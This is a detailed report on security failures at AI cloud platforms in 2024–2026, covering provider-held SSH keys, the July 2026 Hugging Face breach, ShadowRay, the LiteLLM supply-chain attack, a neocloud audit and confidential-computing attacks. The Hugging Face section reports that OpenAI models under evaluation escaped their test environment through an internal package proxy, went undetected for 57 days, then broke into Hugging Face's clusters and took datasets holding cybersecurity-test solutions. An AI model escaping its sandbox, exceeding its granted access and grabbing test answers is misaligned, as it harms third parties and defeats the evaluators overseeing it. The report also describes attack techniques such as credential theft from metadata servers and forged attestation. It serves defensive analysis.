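Providers often hold keys to customers' machines. At one cluster in the audit, the provider confirmed that its SSH key gave access to every node without a password and with full administrator rights. Such keys make support and automatic setup easier, but anyone who steals one can log in to customers' machines with the same access as the provider.

NVIDIA faced this risk in October 2026 with Brev, a service that gives developers access to cloud GPU machines. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that NVIDIA found unauthorised activity on the platform between October 4 and October 20. In a notice to affected customers, the company wrote that the intruders may have obtained information including the SSH keys Brev had set up. NVIDIA replaced the keys on customers' machines and found no evidence that anyone had misused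 them.

NVIDIA hasn't published how the intruders got in or how far they went, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026), so it is impossible to tell which boundary failed. It is also hard to judge how reassuring the lack of evidence is, because a login with a stolen key looks much like a login by the key's rightful owner. The best evidence would be the login records on customers' own machines, if an intruder hadn't altered them.

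Replacing a key doesn't undo anything an intruder did while the old one worked. A Brev customer who kept cloud passwords or access tokens on a machine during those 16 days should replace them too, and should check whether the machine accepts any unfamiliar SSH keys, since an intruder could have added one.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and added Brev to the list on November 2. The public reports described attackers searching for stored credentials, especially those that gave access to AI models, though the attacks had no single flaw in common. In two cases that Read and McCarthy traced further, someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes of the breach at the platform that held it, so a platform that takes two weeks to notice an intruder will usually be too late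 to stop attackers from trying the keys they steal.

Intruders can also get into customers' accounts through access the customers deliberately gave the platform. Users of the data platform Qubole had set up roles in their own Amazon accounts that Qubole's account could assume. Between October 14 and October 26, an attacker assumed those roles using credentials from an Amazon account associated with Qubole. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, report that the attacker read stored data and collected secrets in several customers' environments. Amazon's access controls worked as the customers had configured them.

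A breach can also spread through a longer chain of companies. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, rented development machines from an outside cloud provider. Attackers breached that provider on October 23 and used it to reach the Fireworks machines the next day. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers gained access to datasets, invoices and other internal data. Notion, a workplace-software company and Fireworks customer, then had to investigate what had happened to its own customers' data.

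### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Far more is public about an earlier breach at Hugging Face. Anyone can upload a dataset to the site, and Hugging Face's own programs, called workers, process it automatically so that visitors can preview the contents. These workers run on Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, so they process strangers' files on machines that also hold the platform's credentials.

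The attack ran from July 9 to July 13. The intruders were OpenAI models under evaluation, which had left their test environment through an internal package proxy. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its first account on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on July 21.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with a malicious uploaded dataset. Flaws in the software that processed the dataset let the intruder read the processing worker's files and run code. The intruder then gained control of a node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

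The worker could get the credentials of the node it ran on from the cloud's metadata server, although it had no need to act as that node. The cluster also had no rule to reject containers with access to the host's disk, according to Nanos and colleagues. A program that should have been confined to one container could therefore take over the machine.

The worst failure came at 22:43 UTC on July 11, when, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruder obtained the credential of a shared account that connected internal systems. A setup mistake had put the account in a Kubernetes group whose members have unlimited rights, so the credential gave the intruder administrator rights on several clusters. The last recorded action came about 39 and a half hours later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the network connection.

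Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. But an automated attacker can keep trying after thousands of failures, and this one made 7,677 attempts on July 11 alone, or about one every 11 seconds. A human intruder might never have tried the shared account.

The damage was smaller than these rights would have allowed. The table combines Hugging Face's findings, OpenAI's technical report as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and a list of effective defences from Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

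| Part of the platform | What the intruder reached | What it didn't reach or change |
|---|---|---|
| Production servers | Ran code on 41 and fully controlled at least one | Nothing further made public |
| Internal data | Five datasets with solutions to cybersecurity tests, and an internal database | Didn't change the database, and network records rule out bulk copying |
| Users' content | Records of searches made through the dataset service | No tampering found in public models, datasets or apps |
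| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and gained permission to change code | No unauthorised changes found, and a security policy blocked a malicious build script |
| Cloud account | Several credentials | The credential store refused 84 requests, and no attempt to change cloud resources succeeded |
| Published software | No successful changes found | Packages and container images matched their expected hashes |

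The damage was limited partly because the models were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and the datasets they took contained solutions to tests of that kind. An intruder trying to plant malicious code or steal private models could have done more harm in the same 39 hours.

But some of Hugging Face's defences worked. A managed database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so the intruder couldn't connect to it. The build system blocked the malicious script even though the intruder had permission to propose changes. These defences had their own rules and didn't depend on the Kubernetes permissions that had failed.

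Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but no independent analysis had confirmed its account, according to noze. The comparison of published software with known hashes is the most convincing evidence because others can repeat it with their own copies.

Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, partly because the system rated their severity too low. The worst of the attack also took place on a Saturday. One of the fixes was to make sure a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

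Hugging Face also had difficulty finding out what the intruder had taken, because the intruder had disguised the stolen data. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that a fuller analysis later found, so relying on it could have left the other stolen credentials in use. The company used AI models to decode the rest. Commercial models refused because the logs were full of attack code, so it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would normally take days.

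Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept, and blocked containers throughout the cluster from using the metadata server.

Blocking the metadata server and limiting the shared account matter more than fixing the dataset flaws. Software that processes strangers' files will have more flaws, and the next one should give an attacker no more than control of a single worker with few rights. These measures might not have stopped this attack, because the intruder also found other keys, including one that let it create valid login tokens. But without an administrator account that worked on several clusters, it would have needed a separate way into each.

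### The same fault in 2024 and 2026

Wiz had found similar problems at three AI platforms in 2024. At Hugging Face, its researchers uploaded a malicious model to a service that ran models for users, got the node's credentials from the metadata server, and used them to gain more access to the cluster. Wiz recommended blocking containers from that server. At Replicate, the researchers reached the shared job queue described earlier. At SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, they started with an ordinary training job and found an old management service that required no password and gave them administrator rights over the cluster and access to customers' cloud credentials. All three companies fixed the problems, and Wiz reported no theft of customers' data.

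Hugging Face's 2024 repairs covered a different service from the one that failed in 2026, but node credentials were reachable in much the same way in both. The company had fixed the reported case without removing the same weakness everywhere.

In nearly all these cases, the platform gave one credential or service power over many customers and left it where one customer, or a stranger's file, could reach it. The dashboard's key could read everyone's metrics, the kubelets could run commands in everyone's containers, and Hugging Face's shared account could control several clusters. Brev fits only partly, because its keys opened many customers' machines but nobody outside NVIDIA knows how the intruders reached the keys. The remedy is to give each customer, and each program that handles a customer's files, a credential that works only for that customer's data. The service that holds the data must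 then check the credential on every request.

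## How common are these failures, and have attackers used them?

The table sorts the main failures by the strongest public evidence for each. Researchers can demonstrate a flaw on their own machines that no real provider has, and flaws in real services can exist for years before an attacker uses them.

| Failure | Strongest public evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious release of a genuine package | Real attack | LiteLLM, March and October 2026 |
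| Management service that requires no login | Real attack | Open Ray clusters, since 2023 |
| One credential with power over several clusters | Real attack | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| Break-in through the GPU driver on a shared host | Real attack | NHN Cloud, December 2026 |
| One customer running code in another's environment | Testers on a live platform | The 2026 neocloud audit |
| Wrong partition keys on an InfiniBand fabric | Testers on a live platform | The 2026 neocloud audit |
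| Altered firmware left for the next customer | Testers on a live platform | IBM's SoftLayer, 2019 |
| Side channels between GPU partitions | Laboratory | PAGE404 |
| Bit flips in GPU memory | Laboratory | GPUHammer and GPUThor |

Attackers have mostly used stolen credentials and publicly accessible services, which also take the least effort to exploit. There is less evidence about state attackers. Amazon linked one set of malicious packages to North Korea, but most of the known attackers are criminals or unidentified. The Hugging Face intruder was a group of AI models under test.

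### The neocloud audit as a study

The 2026 neocloud audit is the broadest set of tests on live platforms. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July, while preparing a new edition of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating system for GPU clouds. The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers had an ordinary customer's access. They also interviewed providers and their customers about things a customer can't inspect, such as how providers update firmware.

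The testers looked only for flaws that were already public, some of them for more than three years. Most tests compared software versions with the vendors' security bulletins or checked whether a service was configured correctly. In some cases the testers also built a working attack to show the provider what could happen.

| What the testers could do | What made it possible | How many providers |
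|---|---|---|
| See other customers' machine names, activity or other metadata | Open management networks, missing network separation, wrong InfiniBand keys, weak storage permissions, misconfigured dashboards | Not published |
| Escape a container or virtual machine and become administrator | Outdated software | "Multiple" for NVIDIAScape, otherwise not published |
| Read other customers' data, including traffic to public AI models | Misconfigured Kubernetes services | Not published |
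| Run code in another customer's environment | Several of these faults together | One, between the testers' own accounts |

These results show that such faults exist at companies with paying customers, but not how common they are. One takeover among 25 providers is a rate of 4%. Even if SemiAnalysis had picked the providers at random, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%.

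The sample wasn't random either. The previous edition of SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, from November 2025, lists 84 providers, so the 25 that provided a cluster for full testing are a minority. A provider with poor security could have declined, or prepared the test machines with unusual care. Either would make neoclouds look safer than they are. But the provider that had set no management key on its fabric blamed the rush to get the machines ready for the test, so some of its customers may have had better-configured clusters than the testers. The testers also seem to have looked hardest where early results were bad, and could have missed faults elsewhere.

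SemiAnalysis sells research about this industry, and *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) promotes the company's forthcoming ratings and free testing program. The article stated that no payment from clients depends on a provider's rating. Outsiders can't check the worst findings because the article doesn't name the providers concerned. But every tested provider received the findings and instructions for reproducing them, and in each case either the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers verified one. The findings are therefore unlikely to be invented, though the article may favour the alarming ones.

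The full ClusterMAX 3.0 report could supply the missing rates, but it had not come out when the audit appeared at the end of August.

### Attacks on open Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Its users have included Uber, Amazon and OpenAI. A user sends a job to Ray's dashboard, and Ray runs it on those machines. The dashboard didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run commands on the machines.

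In late 2023, researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the missing login. It argued that Ray is meant to run users' code, and that the documentation tells users to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network. Anyscale planned to add a permission check later, but said this was complicated and might break existing programs.

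Oligo Security, which named the flaw ShadowRay, found that Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged users to open the dashboard on all of a machine's network interfaces, which can expose the dashboard to the internet if there is no firewall. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but many scanners did not report it because its public record was labeled "disputed". Anyscale was right that Ray is safe on a private network, but its guide made the warning to keep Ray on one easy to miss.

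Attackers were exploiting the missing login requirement by September 2023, before the flaw became public. By March 2024, Oligo Security had found hundreds of compromised clusters with thousands of servers. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

Most of the clusters were running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers remote control. Ray's job history showed that the attackers had copied password hashes. They could also have taken database passwords, SSH keys, OpenAI and Hugging Face tokens, and the models, but Oligo Security doesn't show that they copied any models.

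*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. The researchers had confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, which are decoys for studying attackers, so the figure is not a count of victims. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because a caption in the same report calls it tenfold, which would put the total far below 230,000.

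These attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processors so that its owner wouldn't notice, and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. When GitHub closed the account that distributed their malware, they had a new one within two hours.

The second campaign did take credentials, including a password with full rights over a company's production database. On another server, the attackers could access a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Downloading it at 10 Gbit/s would have taken just over three minutes, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report that anyone copied it.

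The attackers came in from the internet through a service that the clusters' own users had left open. Better isolation between tenants wouldn't have prevented any of this, and a team that rents whole servers can make the same mistake.

### Who lost what after the March attack on LiteLLM?

In August 2026, security companies published counts from an archive of files that TeamPCP had apparently collected from victims' build pipelines in March. News reports put the damage at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines.

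The second number is probably a mistake. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files in the archive. A single pipeline can produce many files. Only 118,829 of the files in the archive were data dumps from build machines, and Hudson Rock matched these dumps to 2,488 business domains. According to CPO Magazine, CloudSEK, the company behind the headline figures, warned that they describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that every listed organisation was a victim.

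LiteLLM wasn't the main source of these files either. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) appeared before March 24, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The first record dates from 18 minutes after TeamPCP published its malicious version of Trivy on March 19. TeamPCP could therefore have first reached at most 103 of these organisations through LiteLLM.

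The number of LiteLLM victims may be much higher than 103. The archive holds files from build pipelines, but the malware also ran on laptops and servers, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads.

An organisation can appear in the archive without having lost anything valuable. Volkswagen's entry has 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) gives an average of about 36 secrets per organisation. A secret in the archive has left its owner's control, but Corgea points out that this doesn't prove an attacker used it successfully.

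Far fewer organisations have publicly confirmed losses. SOCRadar cites an assessment by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, that attackers used the Trivy stage to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 GB of compressed data. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

The case closest to model training involves Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach through LiteLLM. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* adds that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than 4 TB, which Mercor hadn't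 confirmed. If the stolen data included AI companies' training material, the thieves got it from a supplier without attacking the companies' own training environments.

### The arrests of August 2026

Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Perth on August 26 and accused them of belonging to TeamPCP. Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that they face 14 charges between them. The charges are allegations.

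ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of the press conference, gives the police's own estimates. They believe the group's malware potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over half a million credentials and at least 300 GB of data. They put the victims' clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures aren't comparable with the archive counts, because they cover everything the police attribute to the group.

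In a July interview with KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the group's self-described spokesperson claimed to have earned about $20,000 in total and to have stopped just before the LiteLLM attack. Nobody has confirmed either claim.

The arrests probably won't end this kind of attack. In May, somebody published the source code of TeamPCP's worm, which uses stolen credentials to add itself to more packages. The group then offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack carried out with it. An analyst at Google told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was a community of individually skilled people, not a gang with a single operator. The second attack on LiteLLM came eight weeks after the arrests, although nobody has publicly linked it to TeamPCP.

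### Has one customer stolen another's model?

No public account of the audit, the Ray campaigns, the LiteLLM attacks or the October 2026 breaches confirms that one customer of a shared platform stole another's weights or training data.

The Hugging Face breach comes closest, because the intruder got in by uploading a dataset, as any user can. But the intruder wasn't an ordinary customer, and the datasets it took held test solutions. In the Fireworks breach, attackers reached datasets through a cloud provider, but nobody has said that they were customers of that provider.

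A victim of such a theft might well not know about it, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. If the thief copies the model from the host or the storage system, the evidence is in the platform's logs. Customers usually can't see those logs, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to alter them.

Even well-funded companies can take weeks to notice misuse of their own systems. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, OpenAI's models first attacked the company's internal package proxy on May 8, and OpenAI discovered this 57 days later, on July 4. OpenAI found out only because the models had used the proxy so heavily that it broke down.

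Some victims can't find out they were affected even when the stolen data turns up. Vectra AI quotes Hudson Rock as finding that many files in the TeamPCP archive contained highly sensitive secrets but no clear sign of whose they were.

Providers also have reasons not to disclose these failures. A cloud company may lose customers if it admits that they could read one another's data, and breach-reporting laws mostly concern personal data, which model weights usually aren't. The marketing team that asked SemiAnalysis to drop a finding about its fabric cited damage to the brand. Outsiders have little incentive to look for such flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays people for reporting them.

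The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that theft between customers doesn't happen, though somewhat better evidence that ordinary criminals rarely attempt it. The attackers in both Ray campaigns had access to models but chose to mine cryptocurrency, which pays immediately, whereas a stolen model needs a buyer. A competitor or an intelligence service that wanted the model for itself would have no reason to reveal the theft.

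### Has AI made attacks faster?

AI companies and security companies have warned throughout 2026 that AI has changed cybersecurity. Nanos and colleagues quote the claim that "AI has fundamentally changed the tempo of cybersecurity" and cite reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of vulnerabilities. They expected to see the change in public data but mostly didn't.

Their main test compared quarterly counts of CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) for NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and found no clear rise. The Linux kernel was on course for a record number of CVEs in August 2026, but June had been about average, and the overall change wasn't statistically significant.

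They found an increase among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software, compared with similar organisations outside it. They treat this result cautiously because members have an incentive to publicise their fixes and because the team had run many other tests without finding anything. CVEs in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software also rose sharply, but so did the amount of code and the number of people using it.

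CVE counts are a poor measure of attacks, however. They record only the flaws that people find and publish, and overloaded human reviewers can delay publication. They also leave out most of what went wrong in the incidents above, such as stolen publishing tokens, a provider's wrong partition key and an administrator account with too much power. ShadowRay had a single disputed CVE, regardless of how many servers attackers used it to take over, so CVE totals would hardly change if AI doubled the number of such attacks.

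Individual incidents provide better evidence. SOCRadar traces the theft of Trivy's credentials in February to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, which exploited a mistake in Trivy's build pipeline. Trivy's maker replaced the credentials but didn't cut off all access, and three weeks later TeamPCP used the access that remained. The LiteLLM attack in March therefore began with a break-in by an automated agent. At Hugging Face, AI models carried out the whole intrusion.

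AI also helps less skilled attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the comments and structure of the malware in the second Ray campaign that a language model had probably written it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told KrebsOnSecurity that language models have made it much easier to turn a published technique into a working campaign, and that the attackers who use them this way can be careless and leave evidence everywhere. The March LiteLLM malware had a bug that exposed it within minutes, which is consistent with that carelessness, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the malware.

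The audit by Nanos and colleagues doesn't fully support their claim that open models make it "trivial" to turn a published flaw into an attack. With help from AI models, they built their attack between two customers in an afternoon. But they wrote much of their test code by hand, because the leading commercial models often refused to help and the most permissive open model sometimes produced attacks that didn't work.

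Attackers have clearly used AI to carry out and speed up some attacks, but nobody has measured how much it has increased the number of attacks. The effect of faster attacks depends on how quickly a provider installs updates. Suppose a provider updates once every 30 days and somebody publishes a flaw and its fix on a random day. An attacker who needs a week to build an attack will be ready before the update 77% of the time (23 days out of 30), and one who needs half a day will be ready 98% of the time. Using AI to speed up the attack makes only a modest difference in this case because the provider was already too slow. A provider that installs every fix within two days would be safe from the first attacker but might not be safe from the second.

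## Can hardware encryption remove the need to trust the platform?

A customer can't make its provider install updates faster, but it can try to limit what a break-in at the provider exposes. Encrypting disks and network traffic protects data only while it is stored or moving. Software has to decrypt a checkpoint before a GPU can train on it, and the weights then stay readable in memory for as long as the job runs. Anyone who controls the host or its hypervisor can copy them.

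Confidential computing is meant to protect data while it is being processed. The hardware isolates a customer's job from the owner of the machine and signs a statement that it is doing so.

### From the processor to the GPU

The protection starts with the virtual machine's memory, which the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. AMD calls its version of this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but if it reads the memory, it gets only encrypted data.

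The GPU then starts in a confidential mode and blocks the host from reading its protected memory. As Jain and colleagues explain, the weights sit there unencrypted behind access controls, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. An attacker would have to get past those controls or tap the memory inside the GPU's package, which is much harder than tapping a memory module on the motherboard. Some descriptions, including *C8s* (2026), incorrectly state that this mode encrypts the GPU's memory.

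Data also has to travel between the two chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual method, called a bounce buffer. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in an ordinary part of memory that anyone on the host can read. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it internally.

The last step is attestation. The processor computes a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with and signs it with a key that the processor's maker has certified. The GPU signs its own report with a key that NVIDIA builds into the chip. A verifier checks both signatures, then compares the GPU's driver and firmware with approved values that NVIDIA publishes, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. Attestation resembles the measured boot that NVIDIA's Infra Controller uses, except that the customer can check the evidence without relying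 on the provider.

### Releasing a checkpoint key

Suppose a team stores an encrypted 980 GB checkpoint on the platform and keeps the 32-byte key on a server in its own office. When a job starts, the office server sends the job's virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair and requests hardware reports that include the random number and a hash of the public key. If the reports match the team's policy, the office server encrypts the checkpoint key with that public key, so only this virtual machine can read it.

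| Who asks for the key | What the office server finds | Does it release the key? |
|---|---|---|
| The approved image, with eight GPUs in confidential mode | Everything matches | Yes |
| The same image after the operator added an SSH key | A different image hash | No |
| The approved image, with one GPU in normal mode | Confidential mode is off | No |
| The approved image, with an outdated GPU driver | The driver isn't on the approved list | No |
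| Somebody who sends copies of yesterday's reports | An old random number | No |
| An approved image that contains a compromised package | Everything matches | Yes |

The important limitation, in the last row, is that attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish whether it is safe. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time step at startup, so packages that a job downloads later normally don't appear in the report. A team that wants to check its packages this way has to build them into the image first.

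### What it costs

Calculations inside the GPU barely slow down. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix arithmetic on a B300 runs at 99.8% of normal speed. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication.

A processor controls a GPU by sending it many small commands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that each command took 15.7 microseconds on a B200 in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 microseconds normally. One language model needed about 185 commands for each round of new tokens, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. It also has to keep the processor from waiting each time the GPU returns a token.

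The table puts two sets of measurements in the same unit, the share of throughput lost. The second set comes from Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

| Work | Hardware | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, adapted software | 1 B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
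| Inference, adapted software | 4 B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, adapted software | 8 B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training all weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 8 B300s | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Training a LoRA adapter for that model | 8 B300s | 30% | Verma and Drean |
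| Training all weights of a 31-billion-parameter model | 8 H200s | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Training a LoRA adapter for that model | 8 H200s | 32% | Verma and Drean |

The 3% loss for inference on eight GPUs applies to fairly long answers. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss rose to about 14%. NVIDIA reports losses of 1% to 7.5% on B300s, also with adapted software.

Training has a higher overhead because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. The relative overhead is highest for training adapters, which takes less arithmetic per step than full training but much of the same communication. Asad and Grunseid report a training overhead of 10% to 13%, but this range excludes their own 8-bit run.

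They used different models and software from Verma and Drean, who ran each training test only once per mode. All four work for companies that specialise in confidential AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the losses. It is reasonable to plan for a loss of 10% to 30% when training on one eight-GPU server. At $5 per GPU-hour, a ten-day run on such a server costs $9,600 without protection. The losses in the table would add roughly $1,300 to $4,600.

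Both studies trained only on eight GPUs. Full training on a single GPU should lose less speed because it doesn't exchange results with other GPUs, but small jobs that send many commands could still slow down noticeably. Confidential mode also disables the usual GPU profiling tools, which engineers use to find out why a training run is slow.

### Why the 2025 estimates were so much worse

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training steps on four protected GPUs took, on average, 8.68 times as long as they did without the protection. For GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, they took 41.6 times as long.

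NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for this kind of training, so the researchers emulated the encryption with their own programs, which ran on the GPUs' ordinary cores. To combine results once, each of n GPUs performed 4(n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption, including checks for tampering. GPT-2-XL combined results 142 times per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 rounds per step. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

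Those multiples are no longer a useful forecast, because newer GPUs have dedicated encryption hardware. The advice about larger batches probably still holds, because Verma and Drean found that every exchange between Blackwell GPUs, however small, took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode.

### Traffic between GPUs and between servers

On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, the confidential mode for several GPUs does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a server. The mode also requires the provider to assign all eight GPUs and their four switch chips to one virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. In a forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, NVIDIA confirmed that an attacker with physical access could read the NVLink traffic but argued that suitable equipment would be hard to get.

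Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. This encryption is probably not the only reason confidential training is slower, although Asad and Grunseid, who measured 10% to 18% less bandwidth on B200s, attribute the whole slowdown to it. The H200s that Verma and Drean tested don't encrypt NVLink traffic, yet they had nearly the same delay per exchange and lost about as much training throughput as the B300s.

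NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area from one server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Microsoft Azure among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

It is still unclear how much confidential mode slows training across many servers. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode on B200s blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU on that path. The usual H100 fabric provides 50, so a run that needs all of that bandwidth would have only a fifth of it, though they didn't test training across servers.

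A newer standard, TDISP, should remove this detour by letting the virtual machine include GPUs and network cards in its protected area. The processor, GPU and network card must all support TDISP, which wasn't yet available on the tested system.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
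|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Theft of attestation keys from SGX, Intel's system for protecting single programs |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | Forged attestation for Intel TDX, and theft of signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP |

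The cost of the WireTap equipment comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM's interposer alters the signals to memory so that two addresses point to the same location, which lets an attacker reach protected data through the wrong address. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff would have enough access to carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace.

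WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. They work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can learn what known values look like in encrypted form and recognise them later. When the processor signs an attestation report, it looks up entries in a table, and the sequence of lookups reveals the signing key piece by piece.

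In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe building their interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that they also had to modify the host's kernel, but a malicious operator already controls the kernel. Schneier on Security says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about 15.

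The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, while running the job with no protection. In the checkpoint example, the report would have matched exactly and the office server would have released the key.

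A forger can use a key stolen from any accepted processor, not just one in the machine the customer rented, to make an ordinary server look protected. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that customers accept only particular processors that they know are in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run.

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the vulnerabilities behind these attacks in current processors. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption isn't meant to stop them, although it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer chips as extra protection against Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no fix. Fixing the vulnerabilities requires new memory-encryption hardware.

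The chip makers' documents excluded physical attacks before 2025, so their position is consistent. But confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, whose staff can open the server. The technology does greatly reduce the number of people a customer has to trust, because an administrator with only remote access can no longer simply read the job's memory. The customer still has to trust the chip makers and whoever controls the building.

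### Attacks that need no physical access

Whether attestation can be trusted depends on the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's built-in security processor and extracted the secret used to derive its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can forge attestation reports that show up-to-date firmware. A team that relies on attestation should therefore leave Milan off its list of approved processors.

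Outsiders know less about the GPU's defences. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, whose authors reported several security findings to NVIDIA, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

The table shows how confidential computing affects the threats from earlier sections, assuming that the team checks attestation before releasing any keys and that nobody can forge the reports.

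| Threat | Does confidential computing stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curious operator with remote access | Yes | The host sees only encrypted data |
| Captured host or hypervisor | Stops reading, but not shutdown or deletion | The attacker still controls the power and the storage |
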